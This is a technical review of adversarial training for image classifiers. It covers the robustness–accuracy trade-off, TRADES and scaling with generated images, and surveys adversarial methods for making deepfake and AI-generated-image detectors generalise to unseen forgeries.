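The strongest case for removing non-robust features comes from medicine. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the mislabelling experiment on five sets of small medical images, with changes of at most 4/255 in ℓ∞. Networks trained only on non-robust features did better than chance on all five. On tissue slides they reached 59.2%, where guessing would give about 11%, and on chest X-rays for pneumonia 81.6%, where guessing would give 50%. (These are averages of the accuracy on each class, so that common classes do not dominate.)

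Mouton and colleagues then tested networks on versions of the images corrupted by changes such as noise, blur, altered contrast and compression. They used a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stability under attack. On tissue slides, it lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1% but raised accuracy on corrupted images from 24.9% to 45.8%. On retinal scans, clean accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.6%, and accuracy on corrupted images rose from 27.7% to 60.9%. The pneumonia X-rays were the only images on which the training did not help.

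These gains are large enough to matter in practice, since the adversarially trained networks were more accurate than the standard networks on the shifted images, despite being less accurate on clean ones. However, the standard networks were trained without augmentation aimed at such corruptions, and Mouton and colleagues note that adding it might narrow the gap. They also tested only one type of network, on 32-by-32-pixel images, and used no data from another hospital or scanner.

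A feature counts as robust if it stays predictive under small perturbations, on average over the training distribution, so a robust feature may not be predictive in new data. Suppose that one hospital's scanner puts a bright mark in the corner of X-rays from its intensive care ward. The mark is a robust feature, but it is spurious and predicts nothing at a hospital without that scanner. A faint texture in the lung tissue might indicate the same disease at every hospital and still be easy for an attacker to reverse. Adversarial training would tend to keep the mark and discard the texture, because it selects features that are stable under small changes, whether or not they remain predictive in a new distribution.

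## Why does adversarial training lower accuracy on ordinary images, and can the loss be avoided?

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images partly because it stops a network from using patterns that are fragile but do predict the label. Researchers disagree about whether every robust classifier must lose accuracy this way, or only those trained with current methods on limited data. Larger networks and millions of generated training images have recovered most of the loss on CIFAR-10, but a substantial loss remains on ImageNet.

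### A task where the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which agrees with the label with probability p, and d weak features, which follow a Gaussian distribution with mean ηy and variance 1:

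x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} ~ N(ηy, 1)

If η is small, a single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but averaging d of them cancels most of the noise. The average has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d. With η = 2/√d, the mean lies two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the sign of the average gives the right label 97.7% of the time. For 10,000 weak features, this η is 0.02.

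Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.04 in this example. Shifting each weak feature by that amount against the label moves its mean from ηy to −ηy. The average of the weak features is then centred two standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.04 cannot flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only x₁ has accuracy p with or without the attack.

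With p = 0.95, the best combination of strong and weak features is about 99.2% accurate on unaltered inputs. But Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has, under this attack, an accuracy of at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 19%. To see why, take 100 typical unaltered inputs. In five of them the strong feature is wrong. A classifier that makes at most one error must get at least four of these five right, which it can do only by following the weak features against the strong one. After the attack, the weak features point to the wrong class in all 100 inputs, and in 95 of them the strong feature correctly disagrees. These 95 look exactly like the unaltered inputs whose strong feature was wrong, so the classifier again follows the weak features at least four times in five, and gets at most 19 of them right. (The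 remaining five inputs, where everything now points the wrong way, do not raise the limit.)

The limit rises to 76% for a classifier with 96% clean accuracy, and to 95% for one with 95% clean accuracy, which the strong feature achieves alone. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that adversarial training leads a linear classifier to use only the strong feature when the weak features are slightly more informative than in the example above. The classifier becomes robust but loses more than four points of clean accuracy. Extra training data would not help, because the conflict comes from the data distribution itself.

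The mislabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues are good evidence that photographs resemble this task in one respect, since networks learned to recognise real classes from fragile patterns alone. The experiment does not show whether a classifier could reach the same accuracy without those patterns.

### How far apart are the classes?

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an even simpler example. Inputs are points on a line, and the correct class alternates at intervals of ε. A perfect classifier exists, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so an attacker can always make it give the wrong answer. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, and no attack can change its answer.

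Both examples assume that inputs from different classes are within the attacker's reach of each other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this is true of real images. They searched each of four image sets for the two training images of different classes that were closest in ℓ∞ distance.

| Image set | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between classes |
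|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures exclude a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. In every dataset, images from different classes are more than twice the attacker's perturbation budget apart, so no image can be within that budget of images from two classes.

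Yang and colleagues then proved that if all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is always right, even under attacks that move an image by any distance less than r. This classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. If an attacker moves a picture of a cat by less than r, the altered picture is still less than r from the nearest cat and more than r from every image of another class. If the separation measured on CIFAR-10 held for all possible images, r would be 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual limit on attacks. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent.

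The proof is sound, but the measurements support it less than they seem to. The theorem covers every image that could occur, while the measurements cover only the images in the dataset, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Data from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. With 3,072 weak features, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, and 50,000 training inputs, the closest pair from different classes would typically be about 3.8 apart, some 50 times the attack of size 0.07 that defeats every very accurate classifier. The distance is this large because two independent inputs with so many features almost always differ a lot in at least one.

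A small experiment with people suggests that some real classes are close enough for an attack to move an image from one to another. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a very robust CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255, and the network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to label those images. The team members' average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals. The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network.

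They estimate that people would label about 90% of the full attacked test set correctly, but the figure is rough because there were only three participants, all from the research team. Still, changes of 8/255 apparently do sometimes alter what a 32-by-32 image shows. This limits accuracy under attack more clearly than clean accuracy, since people still recognised most of the originals. It could lower clean accuracy too if attacks during training also produce images that no longer match their labels, and preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues indicate that they can.

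A recent theorem gives some support to the view that the loss can be avoided. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, consider two-class problems in which the classifier's boundary can take any shape. They prove that a robust classifier's boundary lies within a distance of order ε or √ε of the ideal one, where ε is the perturbation budget and the order depends on how regular the ideal boundary is. Halving ε therefore halves the bound in the first case and reduces it by 29% in the second. The theorem limits only the distance between the two boundaries, so the loss in accuracy also depends on how many images lie between them.

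### Too little data

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue that a robust and accurate classifier must exist, because people are accurate and do not notice small adversarial changes, and that deep networks are flexible enough to represent it. The invalid images weaken their premise at 8/255, but only for a minority of pictures. They attribute the loss of accuracy to a shortage of images for adversarial training to learn from.

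Extra training data can increase a model's error even when every label is correct. Suppose the task is to predict a number from three inputs, and the true rule is to return the first one. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the correct answer 0. Many weighted sums fit this example, and a common method picks the one with the smallest weights, which here are all zero. If the first input has mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error is 1. A second example, (1, 1, 0), has the correct answer 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are ½, ½ and 0. The first weight is now closer to its true value of 1, but the second has moved away from its true value of 0. If the second input has mean 0 and variance 10 and varies independently of the first, the average squared error rises to ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 10, or 2.75.

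An adversarial example resembles this second example. It adds correct information about images close to one training image, but the network may fit it in a way that makes predictions worse elsewhere. The harm disappears when there are enough examples to determine each weight separately. Consistent with this, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and standard training on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the training set grows.

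Tsipras and colleagues had observed roughly the opposite. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST, but began to reduce it as the training set grew. The two results may come from different parts of one curve relating the accuracy gap to the amount of training data. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues in which, for weak attacks, the gap first widens with more data and then closes. For strong attacks, it remains however much data there is.

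If a shortage of data is the problem, unlabelled images should help, because an ordinary classifier can label them. Robust self-training trains a standard network on the labelled images, uses it to label many new ones, and then trains a second network adversarially on all the images. For linear regression without noise in the target values, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this method gives robustness without increasing ordinary error. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) also found that robust self-training removed most of the loss in accuracy in a toy problem.

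On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images to adversarial training recovered about half of the lost clean accuracy. Standard training reached 95.2%, ordinary adversarial training 87.3%, and adversarial training with the extra images 91.8%. The extra images also raised accuracy under a 20-step attack of 8/255 from 45.8% to 58.5%. A fairer comparison is with a standard network that used the same unlabelled images, which reached 96.4% clean accuracy. The loss was specific to changes in pixel values. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained against the worst of ten random rotations and shifts instead, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%.

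The results of Yang and colleagues fit this account. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, their network correctly classified 99.8% of its training images, and about 93% when they were attacked. On new images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network was evidently large enough to be accurate and robust on the training images, but it generalised poorly to new ones. Without an attack, its accuracy was 16 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, compared with a gap of only 6 points after standard training.

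Dropout narrowed this gap. On house numbers, it raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and left accuracy under attack about the same. Standard training was still more accurate on clean images, by more than 3 points on house numbers and more than 8 on CIFAR-10.

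A classifier that is both robust and accurate could exist without being learnable from data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) points out that human robustness and the success of ordinary deep learning do not together imply that a learning algorithm can find one. The important practical question is how much data and computation it takes to reduce the loss of accuracy.

### TRADES: choosing a point on the trade-off

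Zhang and colleagues devised a training method, TRADES, that lets the user choose how much clean accuracy to give up. They split the errors a classifier makes under attack into two kinds. Natural errors are on images that it gets wrong even without an attack. Boundary errors are on images that it gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary, so that an attacker can push them across:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

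TRADES replaces these error counts with quantities that have useful gradients, and minimises a weighted sum:

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of D( f(x), f(x′) ) ]

Here f(x) is the network's output for image x, and D measures the difference between two outputs. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second is large if a small change to the image can change the output a lot, whether or not the output is correct. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues uses only the loss on the altered image and its label. The factor β, which Zhang and colleagues wrote as 1/λ, sets the weight of the second term. At β = 0, TRADES is standard training.

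The attack in TRADES searches for the altered image that changes the classifier's output the most. It has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the original because the difference in output and its gradient are both zero at the original image. The second term of the TRADES loss does not use the label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and attacked it with a budget of 0.031, about 8/255:

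| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β increases, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a steadily smaller gain in accuracy under attack. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and improves accuracy under attack by 18, while raising it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and improves accuracy under attack by only 1. On MNIST, raising β over the same range lowered clean accuracy only from 99.4% to 99.2%, probably because the digits are easier to tell apart.

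With a larger network, raising β from 1 to 6 increased natural errors from 11.4% to 15.1% of test images and reduced boundary errors from 39.5% to 28.3%. TRADES therefore gives better control over the trade-off without removing it. Later work routinely uses TRADES, usually with β near 5.

### How far the gap has closed

The largest improvements have come from adding training images, most of them artificial. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, on the CIFAR-10 training set alone. They then generated up to 50 million new images of the ten classes and ran TRADES on a mixture of real and generated images. Earlier work had done the same with an older diffusion model, so most of the gain over that work comes from the better generator.

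Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks, varying the size of the network and the number and quality of the generated images, and fitted formulas that predict the loss from these three factors. The formulas indicated that earlier networks had been too large for the number of images they were trained on. With the same amount of training computation, a network with 79 million parameters was about 1 point more accurate under attack than the 267-million-parameter network of Wang and colleagues.

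The next table shows progress on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Accuracy under attack means accuracy against AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that the RobustBench leaderboard uses to compare defences. AutoAttack is a stricter test than the 20-step attacks above.

| Network and training data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, no generated images (2020) | 85.3% | 57.1% |
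| WideResNet-70-16, 100 million images from an older generator (2021) | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 50 million images from a newer generator (Wang and colleagues, 2023) | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| WideResNet-94-16, 500 million training images, mostly generated (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose together in every row. If the two strictly conflicted, as they do in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, a network already at the limit could improve one only by reducing the other. These networks were evidently far from any such limit, which supports the view that much of the loss is due to a lack of data. The best of them is only 1.5 points below the standard network of Raghunathan and colleagues, but this gap understates the loss because the standard network was smaller and used no extra images. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best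 clean accuracy of any network at close to 100%.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict from their formulas that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% as computation increases, close to their estimate of human performance. Reaching that level with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. Better methods could reduce the computation needed. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains the classifier on images generated by a diffusion model and also trains it to match that model's internal features, and reports consistent gains across several image sets.

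Without these resources the loss is still large. In a comparison of small networks, *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists AWP, a well-known method, at 81.1% clean accuracy and 50.1% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, AWP reaches 54.1% and 25.2%. Generated images also helped on CIFAR-100, but Wang and colleagues reached only 75.2% and 42.7% with them. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

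*VanillaBench* (2026) lists a large transformer, Swin-L, that scores 78.8% on clean ImageNet images and 62.1% under AutoAttack after an adjustment called MeanSparse. Its clean accuracy is higher than the 75.8% of the standard ResNet-50 that Gavrikov and colleagues tested. But when *VanillaBench* compared robust networks with standard ones of the same or a similar architecture, the robust networks were still substantially less accurate on clean images. Much of the apparent progress on ImageNet therefore comes from better architectures, which also improve standard networks.

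The size of the accuracy loss also depends heavily on the perturbation budget. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with a fast one-step method. Clean accuracy fell from 89.0% with a budget of 2/255 to 85.7% with 4/255, 79.8% with 8/255 and 71.1% with 12/255.

Varying the attack budget during training reduces the loss of clean accuracy. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) drew the budget at random and left some images unaltered. The same architecture then had 94.2% clean accuracy, 89.0% under attacks of 1/255 and 48.3% under attacks of 8/255. Its clean accuracy was about one point below the 95.2% that Raghunathan and colleagues measured for standard training, although the two papers' training procedures differ.

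### Training separate networks and averaging them

All the methods so far ask a single network to learn from clean and altered images at once. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, divide the work between two networks with the same architecture, called base learners. One trains on unaltered images and the other on adversarial examples, and each can have its own optimiser, learning rate and augmentation. A third network, the global learner, is never trained on images directly. Its parameters are a running average of those of the other two:

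θ_global ← 0.999 · θ_global + 0.001 · ( γ · θ_adversarial + (1 − γ) · θ_clean )

The factor γ sets the balance between the two base learners. Averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless network, so the base learners' parameters must stay close. After an initial period, the method therefore resets both to the global learner's parameters at regular intervals. Only the global learner is used after training, so classifying an image takes no more computation than usual.

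The framework also addresses a second trade-off, in which training against ℓ∞ attacks tends to leave a network weaker against ℓ2 attacks, and vice versa. One version has a base learner for each norm, and another has three base learners, for clean images, ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ2 attacks. Wang, Mo and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on both trade-offs, without a larger network. They also prove that the global learner has a lower expected error if the base learners are well trained, but that is a considerable assumption. The method may give a better compromise between competing goals, but it adds no new images, so it does not address the shortage of data that Raghunathan and colleagues identified.

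### What the loss means under distribution shift

OOD accuracy usually rises and falls with clean accuracy, so a model that loses clean accuracy through adversarial training can be expected to lose OOD accuracy too. Gavrikov and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 was 11.9 points less accurate on ordinary ImageNet than the standard one. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted, this corresponds to a loss of 13.2 points on ImageNet-V2. Adversarial training would need to add that much effective robustness to match the standard model's accuracy there. For the XCiT-S12 transformer, whose clean accuracy fell by 9.7 points, the corresponding loss is 10.8 points.

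Whether a robust classifier can make up for its lower clean accuracy when the data shift depends on which features the shift damages. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, with p = 0.95 and η = 2/√d, the best standard classifier is 99.2% accurate and the robust one, which uses only the strong feature, is 95% accurate. If the weak features carry no information in the new data, as might happen if blur removed fine texture, the standard classifier falls to about 74% and the robust one stays at 95%. If instead the strong feature becomes random, as a background might when the photographs come from another place, the standard classifier still reaches about 95% and the robust one drops to 50%.

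A researcher who wants OOD accuracy rather than security also doesn't need to train against attacks of 8/255. Smaller budgets reduce clean accuracy much less and may be enough for some corruptions. AdvProp, which uses separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images, is designed to avoid the loss of accuracy altogether.

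## Does adversarial training help forgery detectors recognise new kinds of fakes?

In several experiments, adversarial training has helped detectors recognise fakes from unfamiliar forgery methods. The largest gains came from versions that blur images or generate harder fakes. The standard version, which makes small changes to pixel values, helped modestly in some experiments and failed completely in others.

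### Why detectors miss new forgeries

A forgery detector classifies images as real or fake. Some detectors look for deepfakes, in which software has replaced a person's face or altered its expression. Others look for images made entirely by a generative model. Both kinds of detector rely on artefacts, the traces that a forgery method leaves in its output, such as a faint regular grid or a seam where the new face meets the old head.

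Many artefacts are specific to one forgery method, so a detector can identify that method's fakes almost perfectly but do little better than guessing on others. *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026) still treats this as the central problem: detectors often learn signals that predict the label very well in the training data but transfer poorly to other forgery methods.

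Most results below are given as AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real image. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Unlike accuracy, the AUC does not depend on the threshold for calling an image fake.

### Adversarial blurring

Wang, Guo and Zuo (2021), in *Deepfake Forensics via An Adversarial Game*, trained deepfake detectors on three kinds of adversarial example. Additive examples come from FGSM, the one-step attack on pixel values. Spatial examples shift each pixel a short distance in a direction that raises the detector's loss. The third kind, which they devised, blurs the image by an amount that varies from pixel to pixel.

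The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the 9-by-9 square around it. For the pixel in row i and column j, the neighbour u rows and v columns away has the weight

G(u, v) = 1/(2πσᵢⱼ²) · exp( −(u² + v²) / (2σᵢⱼ²) )

where σᵢⱼ is the width of the blur at that pixel. In the simplest version, σ starts at 1 everywhere, and the attack takes one gradient step on the whole map of widths:

σ_adv = σ + ε · ∇_σ L

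The blur becomes stronger where more blurring raises the detector's loss and weaker elsewhere. It removes fine patterns and leaves broad ones almost intact. With σ = 1, stripes that repeat every two pixels keep about 1% of their contrast, those that repeat every four pixels keep 29%, and those that repeat every 40 pixels keep 99%.

In a more elaborate version, a second network, called a generator, takes an image and outputs its blur map in one pass. Wang, Guo and Zuo trained the generator to raise the detector's loss and the detector to lower it, on original and blurred images together:

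min over θ_D, max over θ_G of Σ [ L(x, y; θ_D) + L(G(x; θ_G), y; θ_D) ]

Here θ_D and θ_G are the parameters of the detector and the generator, and G(x; θ_G) is the blurred image. Wang, Guo and Zuo used one generator for real images and another for fakes, because hiding the artefacts in a fake and making a real face look forged require different changes, and a single generator would first have to classify each image as real or fake. Their strongest method combines this two-generator blur with an additive step on the blurred image.

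### Results on unseen forgery methods

Their data came mainly from FaceForensics++, a collection of 1,000 real videos with four forged versions of each, made with DeepFakes, Face2Face, FaceSwap and NeuralTextures. They trained EfficientNet, a convolutional network, on only the real videos and the NeuralTextures fakes, then tested it on fakes from all four methods and on two other deepfake collections, DFD and Celeb-DF. The table gives the AUC in per cent. "Ordinary augmentation" combines random noise, blur and JPEG compression.

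| Test set | Standard training | Ordinary augmentation | Additive examples | Two-generator blur | Blur and additive combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTextures (seen in training) | 98.8 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| DeepFakes | 83.8 | 83.9 | 85.9 | 87.5 | 88.9 |
| Face2Face | 61.2 | 61.3 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 76.1 |
| FaceSwap | 43.6 | 43.7 | 45.0 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| DFD | 74.3 | 74.6 | 75.4 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
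| Celeb-DF | 57.5 | 58.6 | 62.2 | 66.8 | 68.5 |
| Mean of all six | 69.8 | 70.1 | 72.9 | 75.6 | 76.6 |
| Mean of the five unseen sets | 64.1 | 64.4 | 67.9 | 70.9 | 72.3 |

Wang, Guo and Zuo's mean covers all six sets, including the NeuralTextures fakes the detector was trained to recognise. On the five unseen sets alone, the combined method gained 8.2 points. It lost only 0.4 points on the NeuralTextures fakes, a far smaller drop than adversarial training usually causes in object classification.

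The gain is uneven. FaceSwap fakes account for 6.5 points of improvement, but this only brings the detector up to exactly chance on them. The standard detector was below chance, ranking real faces as more suspicious than forged ones. Adversarial training can make a detector use other artefacts, but only ones present in its training images.

A high AUC also does not mean that a detector is ready for use. On Face2Face, the combined method reached an AUC of 76.1% but an accuracy of only 57.9%. The detector ranked the new fakes above real images fairly well, but the threshold that worked for NeuralTextures did not work for Face2Face.

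A stronger attack, with three FGSM steps instead of one, lowered the AUC on Face2Face from 71.1% to 68.1% and gave slightly worse results on the other unseen FaceForensics++ methods. Generators that produced additive or spatial changes gave no improvement over standard training. Only the blur generators helped, perhaps because a blur can only remove detail, whereas an additive change can also add a new pattern to the image.

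Training on more kinds of forgery did not solve the problem by itself. When Wang, Guo and Zuo trained EfficientNet on all four FaceForensics++ methods at all three levels of video quality, its AUC on Celeb-DF was 56.9%, slightly lower than after training on NeuralTextures alone. The combined method raised this to 73.5%, and raised the AUC on FaceForensics++ itself from 97.6% to 98.6%. Three other detectors gained 15 to 17 points on Celeb-DF, so the improvement is not limited to EfficientNet.

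### Results on unseen compression

The pattern was different when only the video quality changed, not the forgery method. A standard EfficientNet trained on uncompressed NeuralTextures videos had an AUC of 66.4% on lightly compressed ones. Training with additive adversarial examples raised the AUC only to 66.5%. Ordinary augmentation with JPEG compression raised it to 95.1%, and the two-generator blur raised it to 95.9%.

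Researchers can anticipate compression and imitate it in training. Once a detector has trained on compressed images, adversarial training adds little, although the adversarial blur still scored higher than JPEG augmentation on heavily compressed videos (72.2% against 68.0%).

Some of these comparisons depend on the network. With Xception, another convolutional network, additive examples did help with light compression, raising the AUC from 65.7% to 79.5%, though JPEG augmentation reached 83.9% and the two-generator blur 95.3%. On unseen forgery methods, Xception averaged 70.0% over all six sets with ordinary augmentation, 69.8% with additive adversarial training and 73.4% with the combined method. Adversarial blurring had an advantage with both networks, but additive examples beat ordinary augmentation with only one.

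### Shortcuts that a small change can erase

Adversarial training suits forgery detection because many of the shortcuts detectors learn are faint, high-frequency and specific to one forgery method. For example, a forgery method might raise and lower alternate pixels of every fake by 2/255. People would not see this checkerboard pattern, but a network could detect it reliably. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 4/255 could remove the pattern from every fake and add it to every real image, so under adversarial training the pattern would no longer predict the label.

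Now suppose that the same fakes have a seam around the face, with skin tones that differ by 20/255 across it. The attacker can reduce the difference only to 12/255, so a detector can still use the seam. A detector that has learned to do this will also recognise fakes from another method that leaves a seam but no checkerboard. Ilyas and colleagues would call the checkerboard a non-robust feature and the seam a robust one. In this example, the robust feature happens to be the one that also works on the other method.

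Wang, Guo and Zuo similarly justify using blur by arguing that some high-frequency artefacts are very easy for networks to find but hard to generalise from. However, ordinary Gaussian blur also removes high frequencies, and it improved EfficientNet's mean AUC by only 0.2 points, so removing fine detail at random is apparently not enough. Adversarial blurring uses the detector's loss to target the patterns the detector currently relies on, and the targets change as the detector does. This explanation fits the results, but it is inferred from them rather than from a direct measurement of which artefacts the detectors stopped using.

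### When adversarial training erases everything

Adversarial training can remove all the evidence a detector uses to recognise fakes if nearly all of that evidence is faint. In *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied several standard forms of adversarial training to detectors of wholly generated images. They used two large datasets, one with fakes from ProGAN, an early image generator, and the other, GenImage, with fakes from eight generators. On both datasets, every detector they tried stayed at about 50% accuracy or below, no better than guessing, with or without an attack. A ResNet-50 trained in the same way to tell dogs from cats did not fail in this way.

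They traced the failure using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Y be the label, Z a network's features for the clean image, and ΔZ the change that an attack makes to them. The information that the attacked features carry about the label is then approximately

I(Z + ΔZ; Y) ≈ I(Z; Y) + I(ΔZ; Y | Z)

The second term stayed low in both tasks. For generated images, the first term also stayed near zero throughout training, which means the network never learned to separate real from fake, even without an attack. Even small adversarial perturbations moved the features of a standard detector much further than those of a standard dog-and-cat classifier.

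The account of erasable shortcuts would predict this for images whose artefacts are all small. A dog differs from a cat in ways that no small perturbation can hide, while a well-made generated image may differ from a photograph only in fine detail. Wang, Guo and Zuo's results do not contradict this. The researchers used one-step attacks, and their generator methods kept the original images in the loss, so the detector could still learn from faint artefacts. Deepfakes also combine a forged face with a real background, which probably leaves larger inconsistencies.

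### Generating harder fakes

Later methods make new fakes that are difficult to detect, which avoids the risk of erasing the evidence. In *Self-supervised Learning of Adversarial Example*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a network called a synthesiser to combine a real face with part of another face. It chose one of ten facial regions, a blending technique and, for one of the techniques, a blending ratio. They rewarded the synthesiser for choices that raised the detector's loss. The detector had to recognise the forgery and, as auxiliary tasks, predict the synthesiser's choice of region, technique and ratio.

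Each detector was trained on forgeries from one FaceForensics++ method and tested on three other deepfake collections. The mean AUC was 66.9% for a standard Xception network and 70.9% with adversarially chosen forgeries alone. With the auxiliary tasks added, it was 71.6% when the forgeries were chosen at random and 76.9% when they were chosen adversarially, a gain of 5.3 points from the adversarial choice alone.

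The range of options available to the synthesiser was just as important. When it chose from general image operations such as rotation, instead of ways to forge a face, adversarial selection reached 71.1% and random selection 71.0%. An adversary evidently helps only if its options include changes that resemble the distribution shift.

Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, studied wholly generated images. They kept the text prompt and the diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, fixed, and used gradient descent to adjust the model's random starting noise until the finished image fooled the detector. This worked for all 1,000 prompts they tried, often within about ten steps. They then added 6,000 such images, labelled as fake, to the training data, and report significantly better detection of images from other generators.

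They argue for this approach on the grounds that changing pixels can hide the artefacts a detector ought to learn and produce images that the generator could never make. An image made from altered noise still passes through the whole generator, so it retains the generator's artefacts. They also conclude from the attack's success that standard detectors rely on shortcuts tied to the starting noise. That conclusion is less secure, because changing the noise can change the entire image, and the detector may have been responding to any part of it.

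Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, changed the generator instead. Their method, PROBE, adds a small set of trainable weights to a diffusion model and adjusts them so that the detector classifies the model's images as real. A penalty keeps each image close to what the unmodified model would produce from the same noise and prompt. Cao, Tu and colleagues then fine-tuned the detector on 20,000 of the new fakes, together with real images and ordinary fakes.

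They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on real and fake images, over seven benchmarks. It rose from 63.5% to 78.1% for a ResNet-50 and from 87.4% to 93.9% for DINOv2, a large transformer pretrained on images. They also compared ways of obtaining the extra training images for the ResNet-50, on five of the benchmarks:

| Extra training images | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
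| None | 62.9% |
| Ordinary fakes from the same generator | 67.5% |
| The ordinary fakes after a PGD attack on their pixels | 70.6% |
| Fakes from a PGD attack on the generator's latent variables | 70.2% |
| PROBE fakes | 76.0% |

More than half of the gain from pixel attacks comes from having more fakes. Compared with adding ordinary fakes, pixel attacks add 3.1 points and PROBE adds 8.5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues observed a collapse with pixel attacks, but the attacks helped here, where they supplemented the original training data and did not replace it.

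PROBE did not help the ResNet-50 detect images from BigGAN, an older generator whose images have a distinctive grid-like frequency pattern. Balanced accuracy on these images was 50.0% before PROBE and 49.4% after. The overall figures may also be somewhat too high, because Cao, Tu and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking the detector on all the datasets after each pass through the training data.

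PROBE and the method of Zhou, He and colleagues generate hard fakes against a fixed detector and then retrain it, so they are not strictly adversarial training, which attacks the current model at every step. Repeating the cycle seems to help little, since the second and third rounds of PROBE added only 1.3 and 0.7 points.

### Other routes to generalisation

The best recent deepfake results do not require adversarial examples. In *When Detectors Forget Forensics*, Shuai, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a large network pretrained to match images with captions, on forgeries and found that it still grouped faces by identity. On Celeb-DF, the average similarity between the features of two images was 0.398 higher for images of the same person than for images of different people, up from 0.385 before fine-tuning.

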